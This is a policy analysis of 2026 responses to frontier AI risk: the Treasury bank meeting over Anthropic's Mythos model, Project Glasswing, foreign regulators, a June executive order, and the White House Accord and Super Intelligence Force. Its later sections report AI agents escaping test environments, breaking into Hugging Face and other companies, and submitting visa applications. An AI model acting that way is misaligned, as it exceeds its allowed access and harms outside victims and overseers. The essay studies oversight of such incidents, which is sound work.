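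| Commitment | Outside checks | Reward or penalty | Signers compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Initiative | Close monitoring | Access to funding | Steadier lending |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | None required | Expulsion, never used | No better on pollution, perhaps worse |
| White House AI commitments | None | None | Unknown |

The most consistent finding is that weaker banks and dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join voluntary commitments, so officials should not treat a signature as evidence of good behaviour. AI may be different because the White House began with the leading developers, but nobody recorded how careful those developers were when they signed.

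The evidence for outside monitoring is fairly good. Monitoring was part of the Vienna package, and the Clean Air Act facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them. The case for penalties is weaker, both because the Vienna banks risked losing a reward rather than being fined and because of Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of monitoring from that of money. None of the studies suggests that signing a commitment does much to reduce harm to other people if nobody outside the company checks.

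The 2023 AI commitments resemble early Responsible Care in that both used broad wording, let companies judge their own progress, and carried no realistic penalty for falling short. The Accord of September 2026 at least adds an external auditor. AI developers may also share a reputation, as chemical companies did, because people who hear about one dangerous model may not distinguish between developers. If so, careful companies have a reason to want the others to improve, but careless companies have a reason to blend in with them to avoid scrutiny.

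The Vienna Initiative is a more distant comparison. The banks made one main promise, which supervisors could track in the accounts, and had to keep it through a crisis. AI companies made many promises for an indefinite period. They also did not need money from the White House to survive the year, so officials had less to offer them.

AI is closer to nuclear power than to chemicals in the number of companies involved, so AI developers can watch one another more easily than chemical companies can. But nuclear operators had little reason to race each other, while AI developers have strong reasons to do so and may lose customers if a safety measure delays a release.

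Lack of data is the biggest obstacle to a better answer. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined the programme, and they thought a similar one would be almost impossible in many industries. No equivalent record covered AI developers in 2023. There are also few non-signers to compare with signers, because most of the leading American developers signed within a few months of one another.

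Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. A list of the promised practices that each company already followed when it signed would be even more useful. The White House did not ask companies for either the report or the list in 2023.

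## What did the bank meeting of April 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos model produce?

The bank chiefs who went to the US Treasury on 7 April 2026 made no public promises, so researchers can't score them as they scored the AI companies. Officials had called them in over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Officials feared the model could cause harm, but they cited no specific threat to banks, according to Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*.

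Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell hosted the meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those they summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase couldn't attend. Most of the chiefs were already in Washington for other events, including a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks. According to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026), the invitations went out while they were there.

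Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) that Bessent "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them". Officials also wanted to know that the banks were taking precautions. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, but people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's attendance signalled that the concern was about the financial system and separate from that dispute.

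### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos on the day of the bank meeting and restricted access to it from the start. The restriction was already in place, so the meeting can't have caused it. Anthropic said it still lacked safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Hassett later said the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", which makes the restriction sound like a concession to the government. Senior officials may have influenced it, since Anthropic had briefed them beforehand.

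Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that replaced a normal release. Attackers could use the model to find the same flaws as defenders, so Anthropic gave defenders access first to let them fix what they could before similar models spread. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

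The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them. At launch, software makers had repaired less than 1 percent of the serious flaws that Mythos had found, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck was now confirming flaws, reporting them and getting fixes installed. It also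 expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

That forecast mattered to banks because fixing flaws can take months. Suppose a scan finds 1,000 serious flaws and a bank's engineers can test and install 25 fixes a week. The work would take 40 weeks, and by then attackers may have a similar model. If doubling the team doubled the pace, it would take 20 weeks. Access to Mythos helps with the scan, but senior management has to fund the engineers.

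Anthropic had also promised to report publicly on the project within 90 days, and it published the figure of 10,000 flaws well before then. This deadline was clearer than those of most White House cyber pledges, though Anthropic chose what to disclose. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

### What changed at the American banks

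JPMorgan had access to Mythos before the meeting. Other Wall Street banks began testing it afterwards, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). This wider testing is the result the meeting most plausibly helped bring about, although Anthropic controlled access and it is unclear whether officials arranged any of it. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reported that the Treasury was still trying to get access itself a week later.

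By May several of the largest banks had secretive teams working with Mythos. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* that some of the initial panic had given way to "a long to-do list", and that many banks were working with the intelligence agencies to map threats. Dimon thought JPMorgan had "hundreds of people doing it full time".

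The Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also paused some of their cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. This makes sense if the engineers doing that work would otherwise be preparing for examiners. The pause also meant fewer formal checks on whether the banks were making the fixes, though people familiar with the decision said that examiners were still in contact with the banks.

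Much of the government's other work on AI in finance began before the bank meeting. *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative* (Mcarthur, 2026) reports that in February the Treasury announced six guides to managing AI's risks, written with industry and other regulators. The Treasury had also begun a series of roundtables. Its *AI Innovation Series* (U.S. Treasury, 2026) describes the third, on 27 April, where firms asked for consistent rules on which incidents to report and for an approach that would not punish them for reporting. They also complained that suppliers sometimes adopted AI tools without telling them. None of this work depended on the bank meeting, though Mythos probably made the discussion of cybersecurity more urgent.

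The Treasury announced no money for the banks' defences, and neither it nor the banks appear to have announced a joint exercise. It had told PYMNTS that the meeting was meant to start a coordinated approach and that more would follow (*Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*). A White House task force that included the Treasury was already working on AI security by then.

### Six authorities and one model

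Other countries' financial authorities had to respond to the same model within weeks, which allows a rough comparison.

| Place | First discussion with banks | Setting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 April | Urgent meeting of bank chiefs | More banks testing Mythos; some examinations paused |
| Canada | 10 April | Meeting of the central bank and major lenders | No commitments announced that day |
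| Britain | 22 April | Existing group, meeting already scheduled | Joint statement in May with no new expectations |
| Japan | 24 April | Special meeting with the finance minister | Working group of 36 organisations |
| Singapore | Early May | Meeting of financial chief executives | Taskforce to test tools and write guidance |
| Euro area | Spring | Supervisors' regular contact with banks | Letter in July demanding plans by 31 October |

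Britain already had a suitable forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance co-chair. After its April meeting, the group declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). About three weeks later, however, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury warned that current models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's abilities, and that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become more exposed. They listed steps covering boards, software fixes, suppliers and recovery, but added that the note was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The list may still have had some force, because supervisors can use it when they apply existing rules on keeping British firms' services running.

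The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, and the company agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey wrote that the Bank wanted stronger international coordination on testing such models before wider deployment.

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told bankers that "this is a crisis that is already at hand", Yamazaki reported. Participants at the meeting agreed to set up a task force, and a working group first met on 14 May. Mizuho, one of Japan's three largest banks, chaired the group, and its members included the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Okasaka in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. The group soon had a specific problem to work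 on, an attack that exposes far more flaws than a bank can fix in time. Under a draft plan described in *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*, the bank would then shut down its systems.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) met the heads of major financial institutions, and officials told boards to take responsibility for the risk instead of leaving it to their IT teams (Oh, 2026, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*). A taskforce of regulators, banks, the stock exchange and payment companies began work that month. In July, MAS and the banks' association (ABS) gave it three jobs: sharing experience, testing defensive AI tools and developing guidance (MAS and ABS, 2026). They named the members but set no public deadlines.

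The European Central Bank (ECB) moved more slowly. In April it planned to raise Mythos in its regular dialogue with banks, "unlike in the U.S.", according to Reuters' *ECB to warn bankers about new Anthropic model risks, source says* (2026). Euro-area banks still had no access to the model in July. Frank Elderson of the ECB said this did not excuse inaction, since attackers might soon have similar technology, according to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*.

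In July the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, wrote to bank chief executives telling them to protect systems exposed to the internet, fix flaws faster and improve monitoring. Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that each bank had to submit a plan by 31 October, and that the ECB postponed a separate IT survey to free up staff. American regulators had also eased their demands to free up staff, but the ECB required the plans in return. It also said it would monitor each bank's progress and share feedback on weaknesses across all the plans, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*.

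The ECB's letter does best on the five questions for a lasting outcome. It specifies who must act and by when, and a supervisor checks compliance. Its measure of success is weaker, because a bank can submit a good plan and still fix flaws slowly. It is too early to tell whether the monitoring will last.

The ECB also had three months longer than Bessent and Powell to decide what to ask for. The comparison may be unfair to the Americans, because bank supervision is mostly confidential and the Fed could have made similar demands in private. The largest American banks could also start testing their own systems with Mythos in April, so they had less need for a letter explaining where to begin. Still, Britain and the euro area managed without an emergency meeting, and the ECB made the demand that was easiest to check.

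### A warning without a task

Chief executives control the budgets and staff needed for faster fixes. They can also accept more interruptions to a bank's services while engineers install those fixes, which a head of security may not have the authority to do. A personal warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair makes it hard for chief executives to delegate the response, and it gives security teams an argument for more money. Speed mattered in April because the banks might have had only 6 to 12 months before others built similar models.

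JPMorgan's response fits this view poorly. Its work is the best documented of any bank's, but Dimon missed the meeting and the bank was already a Glasswing partner. Access to the model seems to have been enough to make JPMorgan act. Anthropic had also briefed what a source called "key industry stakeholders" before the release, and the news about Mythos was public on the day of the meeting, so the other bank chiefs would have heard of it soon anyway.

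The meeting can be criticized for warning the banks without giving them a task. Officials did not announce a deadline, a standard or a date for the banks to report back. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to install fixes faster, check their suppliers, limit access to systems and improve detection, but acknowledged that "none of these recommended measures is new". The to-do lists came from weeks of testing with Mythos. Smaller banks were not invited to the meeting, and most could not do this testing because they did not have the model.

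The critics are right that the meeting gave the banks no task, but they can overstate the harm. There is no sign that the warning caused panic among bank customers, and delivering it in private was fairly safe. The meeting probably led some banks to assign people and seek access sooner, perhaps by days or weeks. Outsiders can't check this, because neither the banks nor their supervisors have published how quickly the banks were fixing flaws before and after 7 April. If no major bank suffers a Mythos-style attack, that won't show that the meeting worked, since attackers may not have had the tools. Bessent and Powell could easily have fixed much of this by asking each bank's chief to report in 60 days how many serious flaws the bank had found and how many it had fixed.

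### The executive order of 2 June

Eight weeks after the meeting, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had postponed it two weeks earlier over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The full text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary government testing in four steps:

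1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
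4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen important systems early.

The last two steps look a lot like Glasswing with the government as the first user. The agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement, but it was still a draft when officials reviewed it with companies on 4 August, three days after the deadline.

The order does not require developers to take part, and under its terms the testing section may not be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or approval. It also does not specify what happens if the government finds a model too dangerous to release. But the government has other powers. Anthropic has reported that an export control directive suspended all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

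The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle. Officials told CyberScoop in July that Gold Eagle would use Mythos and other models to look for flaws, and that it received reports through a platform they had developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Banks stand to benefit because a flaw in one supplier's software can quickly become a problem for the whole bank, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) points out. But a lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting a flaw, according to Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026). Firms had raised much the same worry at the Treasury's April roundtable.

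At a Senate hearing on 3 June, Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk. He called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent insisted that the only change was to cut the clearinghouse's deadline from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The two men may have seen different drafts. Later in the hearing, Bessent said the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", and that he had brought AI developers and bank chiefs together to help find that balance.

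Mythos probably did more than the bank meeting to bring about the order. MPA's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns* reports that Anthropic was already talking to the government's cybersecurity and AI-testing agencies in April. The administration had also proposed an AI information-sharing center in 2025. The meeting may have had more influence on the choice of the Treasury to run the clearinghouse. When a congressman asked why the Treasury got it instead of CISA, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest AI threats were aimed at financial gain and that Bessent was "very capable".

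## What have the White House meetings after the AI break-ins of 2026 produced?

When the bank chiefs met Bessent and Powell in April 2026, officials were worried about what an AI model might do. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Officials held three main meetings with AI companies that year, on 4 August, 29 September and 3 December. The meetings have so far produced a testing framework that the public can't read, a two-page agreement and a short list of deadlines, the earliest being 31 December 2026.

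### The break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits that hack with starting the latest push for safety. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models over about six weeks, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Google also confirmed a case, which The Indian Express reported in September under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four of the six companies that signed the Accord had incidents of their own to explain.

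| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic makes the first of its disclosures |
| 4 August | Officials and companies meet about the testing framework |
| By 6 August | OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses its fourth case |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
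| 15 October | The Force adopts its charter |
| 3 December | The Force and the six companies agree on dates |

The dates of the break-ins are harder to establish. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the Accord to the incidents but doesn't date them. The time between a break-in and its disclosure matters because a victim that hasn't noticed an intruder can't secure its systems until someone tells it. In October, officials complained about this kind of delay.

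### An unpublished framework

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies came to the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that they agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models.

The break-ins can't have caused this meeting, because Trump's June executive order had already made the framework due at the start of August, regardless of events in July. The disclosures may have made the companies more willing to agree, but the companies had good reasons to agree anyway, since the review was voluntary and most of them already dealt with the government's testers.

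The public can't see what the companies agreed to. It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. But that doesn't explain why the government also has to hide other details, such as which models are covered and what happens after a bad result. Smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy, according to a Fortune headline. A developer that wasn't at the meeting has little idea what a reviewer would want from it.

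The framework is also poorly suited to preventing break-ins like these. Under the June order, the government sees a model shortly before other trusted partners do. But the models broke into outside systems while companies were testing them, which can happen long before a model is ready for government review. A better review of finished models would not have protected Hugging Face from a test that went wrong.

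### What six companies signed

The chief executives came on 29 September, two months after Anthropic's first disclosure. The meeting began as a closed-door lunch and ended on the White House driveway, where Trump took questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House had reasons to reassure the public as well as to reduce the danger. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, while 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump called the voluntary safety agreement "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection".

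Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and that nobody asked any European company to sign. Microsoft and Amazon had accepted the White House commitments of 2023, so the Accord covers fewer of the big American developers than those commitments did.

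Reports disagree about the document's title. Duball and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as does Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), which links to Trump's original post. Later coverage mostly calls it an accord, so that name is safer, but officials may use both names for the same two-page document.

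Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
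3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider makes an independent assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models become more capable.

Mascellino points out that the promise about hacking is the part that most plausibly came from the break-ins. The rest looks like the way a bank manages risk, a sensible structure in which one group runs the controls, another checks them and an auditor checks both. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that, according to Zuckerberg, the company leaders drafted the principles themselves.

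The weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one developer stops a test the moment a model reaches the open internet, while another only records the event and has someone read the records each Friday. Both auditors could honestly report that the controls operate as intended, even though the second developer's model could spend up to a week inside somebody else's network.

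An internal team can also do its job and be ignored. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. The board committee is supposed to help, because the team would no longer depend entirely on managers to pass on its warnings. How much it helps will depend on whether the directors hear from the team directly and are willing to delay a release.

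None of the four layers covers what a company owes other people after a break-in. The companies didn't promise to notify the victim or the government within a set time, even though several of them had just been through such an incident. The administration took up the issue itself within two weeks.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the September meeting Trump talked about a ten-person board to police AI safety and a new official to lead White House policy on AI. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders already had other jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director.

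The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. At its launch it had "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government", in Stan's words. It can't fine a company or block a model. But its leaders have powers in their other jobs, and Ferguson was already using his at the FTC, which had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments.

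Ferguson's two roles could be a problem or an advantage. A company will probably be careful about what it tells a task force if one of the leaders is investigating it. But the investigation also gives the company a reason to take the Force seriously, and most hosts of emergency meetings have not had that leverage. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, so it isn't clear how much support Ferguson would have for a tough case.

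According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The Force, which did not yet have a charter, responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

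This is the closest thing to an order that any of the meetings has led to, and it deals with the gap in the Accord. But without a law behind it, the Force would have to rely on embarrassment or another agency's powers to punish a company that kept quiet. Companies also need to know what counts as rogue behaviour. A break-in obviously counts, but it is less clear whether one unwanted email sent by a model during a test does, and companies that guess differently will report very different numbers. In mid-November the Force was still discussing national standards for such reports.

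On 15 October it held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
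- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military or harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

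*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows the model well from his time at the SEC. American brokers have such a body, FINRA. The law requires nearly all of them to belong, so they can't leave when it becomes inconvenient, and the SEC can make its rules binding. An AI body without such a law behind it would be more like Responsible Care in its early years.

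### The dates agreed in December

The Force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published five commitments that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

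Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board review is a weaker commitment than the rest, because each company will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

The roadmaps must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and companies must also publish a process for controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that these controls are meant to watch "critical areas" that nobody has defined.

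Four weeks is very little time to find an auditor for something as unusual as a frontier AI model. Some of the companies may already have had an auditor in mind or been working with one. For them, the December meeting would only have set a date for the announcement. That date would still be useful for the others, because a company that had been putting off the decision since September now has to explain itself if it is the only one of the six without an auditor in January.

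The companies did not set a date for the auditors to finish. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December would meet its deadline whether the auditor reported in March or in 2028. The companies also have not promised to publish the results.

Faisal also reports that the Force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This is a slightly odd fit because, as of June, the Forum's members included Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign the Accord, but not Nvidia or Musk's company, which did. Still, the Forum has staff and an agreement on sharing sensitive information, and using it is much quicker than building something new. The companies can also use it to hold the regular meetings on standards that they promised in September.

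At the same meeting, the White House and the companies also responded to days of speculation that an AI breakthrough had made older encryption unsafe. They jointly announced that recent advances do not pose an immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. If they are right, the reassurance was worthwhile, since a panic over encryption could itself do real damage. But most people cannot check the statement and have to trust companies with an interest in keeping them calm.

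### The five questions applied

| Question | August framework | Accord, as signed in September | Accord, with December's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers that choose to take part | Six named companies | The same six |
| By when? | Not public | No dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, with no date for finishing an audit |
| What is the measure? | Not public | Whether controls work as the company intends | Whether the team, auditor, roadmap and standards exist |
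| Who checks? | Government reviewers | An external auditor, reporting to the company's board | The same, with the Force following up |
| Is it still running, years later? | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The December meeting improved the Accord's dates most, and somewhat improved how compliance is measured. The September standard of "robust" controls was too vague for two people to agree on whether a company had met it, but they could agree on whether a company had hired an auditor by 1 January, at least if the company names one.

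The derivatives dealers of 2005 promised a numerical target and monthly figures within three weeks of meeting the New York Fed, while the AI companies took about nine weeks to get from the Accord to a set of dates. The dealers also counted the problem itself, whereas the December list covers teams, auditors and documents. It is reasonable to start with these, because a company needs people and standards before it can measure much. But all six companies could meet every deadline and their models could still break into other companies' systems as often as before.

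The December list could have included the number of such incidents and how many days passed before each victim heard about it. A company that tests more or looks harder will find more incidents, so both figures would be flawed. The dealers' figures had similar flaws when trading grew, but regulators could still see what was happening. The Force has already told companies to report rogue behaviour, so it may get these numbers anyway.

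### Can AI developers police themselves?

Trump mainly argued that the companies have too much to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, according to Scribner and colleagues, and he expected them to police each other. He also argued that outsiders would struggle to oversee the models because they are so complex. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the Accord a statement of voluntary standards that "sets forth expectations". He thought the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI were already obsolete because of technological progress.

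All of this has some merit. The people who best understand these models mostly work for the companies that build them, and Congress moves slowly. The companies also depend on public trust, and an incident at one can hurt the rest.

The part about companies policing each other is the least convincing. Unlike the derivatives dealers, AI developers can't easily catch a rival that cheats, because they can't see its test systems. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, so OpenAI has no special right to read what Meta's auditor finds. The companies' regular meetings may help if they share audit results there, but the Accord doesn't require them to.

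Trump's argument about what companies stand to lose depends a good deal on the law. When a model breaks into another company, much of the damage falls on the victim, and the developer loses money only if customers leave or someone makes it pay. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs say the hack broke a state computer-crime law and that OpenAI can't excuse itself on the grounds that its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws would apply. Trump's argument becomes much stronger if the courts make developers pay for what their agents do, because otherwise a developer can save money on safety at someone else's expense.

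This is roughly what the critics want Congress to settle. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. He said the public bears the costs of that race. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a campaign called Team Human that goes further, demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

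The companies signed the same document, but their leaders didn't seem to agree on its purpose. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, and said developers were "moving together as one". Zuckerberg called the Accord a start and said it wouldn't be the only thing the companies did. On the day he signed, Amodei, who has called for slower development, said only that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", Rugaber and colleagues report.

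Some of the companies Trump is relying on also have close ties to him. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports from federal records. Nobody has shown that this affected the terms of the Accord, and Trump opposed new AI rules in any case. But people who are asked to trust the companies to police themselves might reasonably want the president to be more distant from those making the promises.

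Johnson is right that a law about the details of today's models would date quickly, but a law can leave those details out. New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That rule should still make sense for next year's models. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. For developers covered by the Illinois law, having an external auditor under the Accord may mostly bring forward audits they would soon have had to arrange anyway.

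### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
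| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when a model harms third parties in ways the developer didn't intend |

The SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with the break-ins, because it would give a company like Hugging Face a clearer claim against the developer. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, the Accord would remain the main federal arrangement until well into 2028.

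The Accord does not appear to have helped these bills. Their central idea is that the government should be able to examine a model and stop it, and the Accord provides neither power. The signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify" their four layers later, and a bill that did this would face less resistance from the six companies than any of these three.

The case that the Accord slowed the bills is better but still weak. Duball calls the Accord a stopgap for legislation that Trump still opposes, and a lawmaker who wants to wait can now point to the upcoming audits. The FCC cited phone companies' voluntary steps in the same way when it withdrew its security ruling in 2025. But Congress was at an impasse over AI before anyone signed the Accord. Johnson said Congress had not legislated because of the speed of the technology and the lack of consensus. The Accord also didn't stop members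 of Congress from making proposals that Transformer considers the strongest so far.

In the short run, the congressional calendar may matter more than the Accord. The companies are due to have hired their auditors by 31 December 2026. The current Congress ends three days later, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The new Congress can check whether the companies met their first deadlines before it holds a hearing on any of the three bills.

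## What may officials and companies lawfully agree in the room?

The auditors and internal teams that the six AI companies promised in December raise few legal problems, because each company can hire its own. In the United States, companies can also lawfully do most of what they need to do in the first hours after an incident, including warning each other. The law becomes a real barrier when rivals agree to delay their products together or officials use their powers to suppress speech. Companies worry about much more than these two cases, partly because a lawyer with an hour to decide will usually advise against a conversation that might be risky.

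### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so companies can't defend such an agreement by explaining why they made it. Price-fixing is one of these, and an agreement to limit output is usually another.

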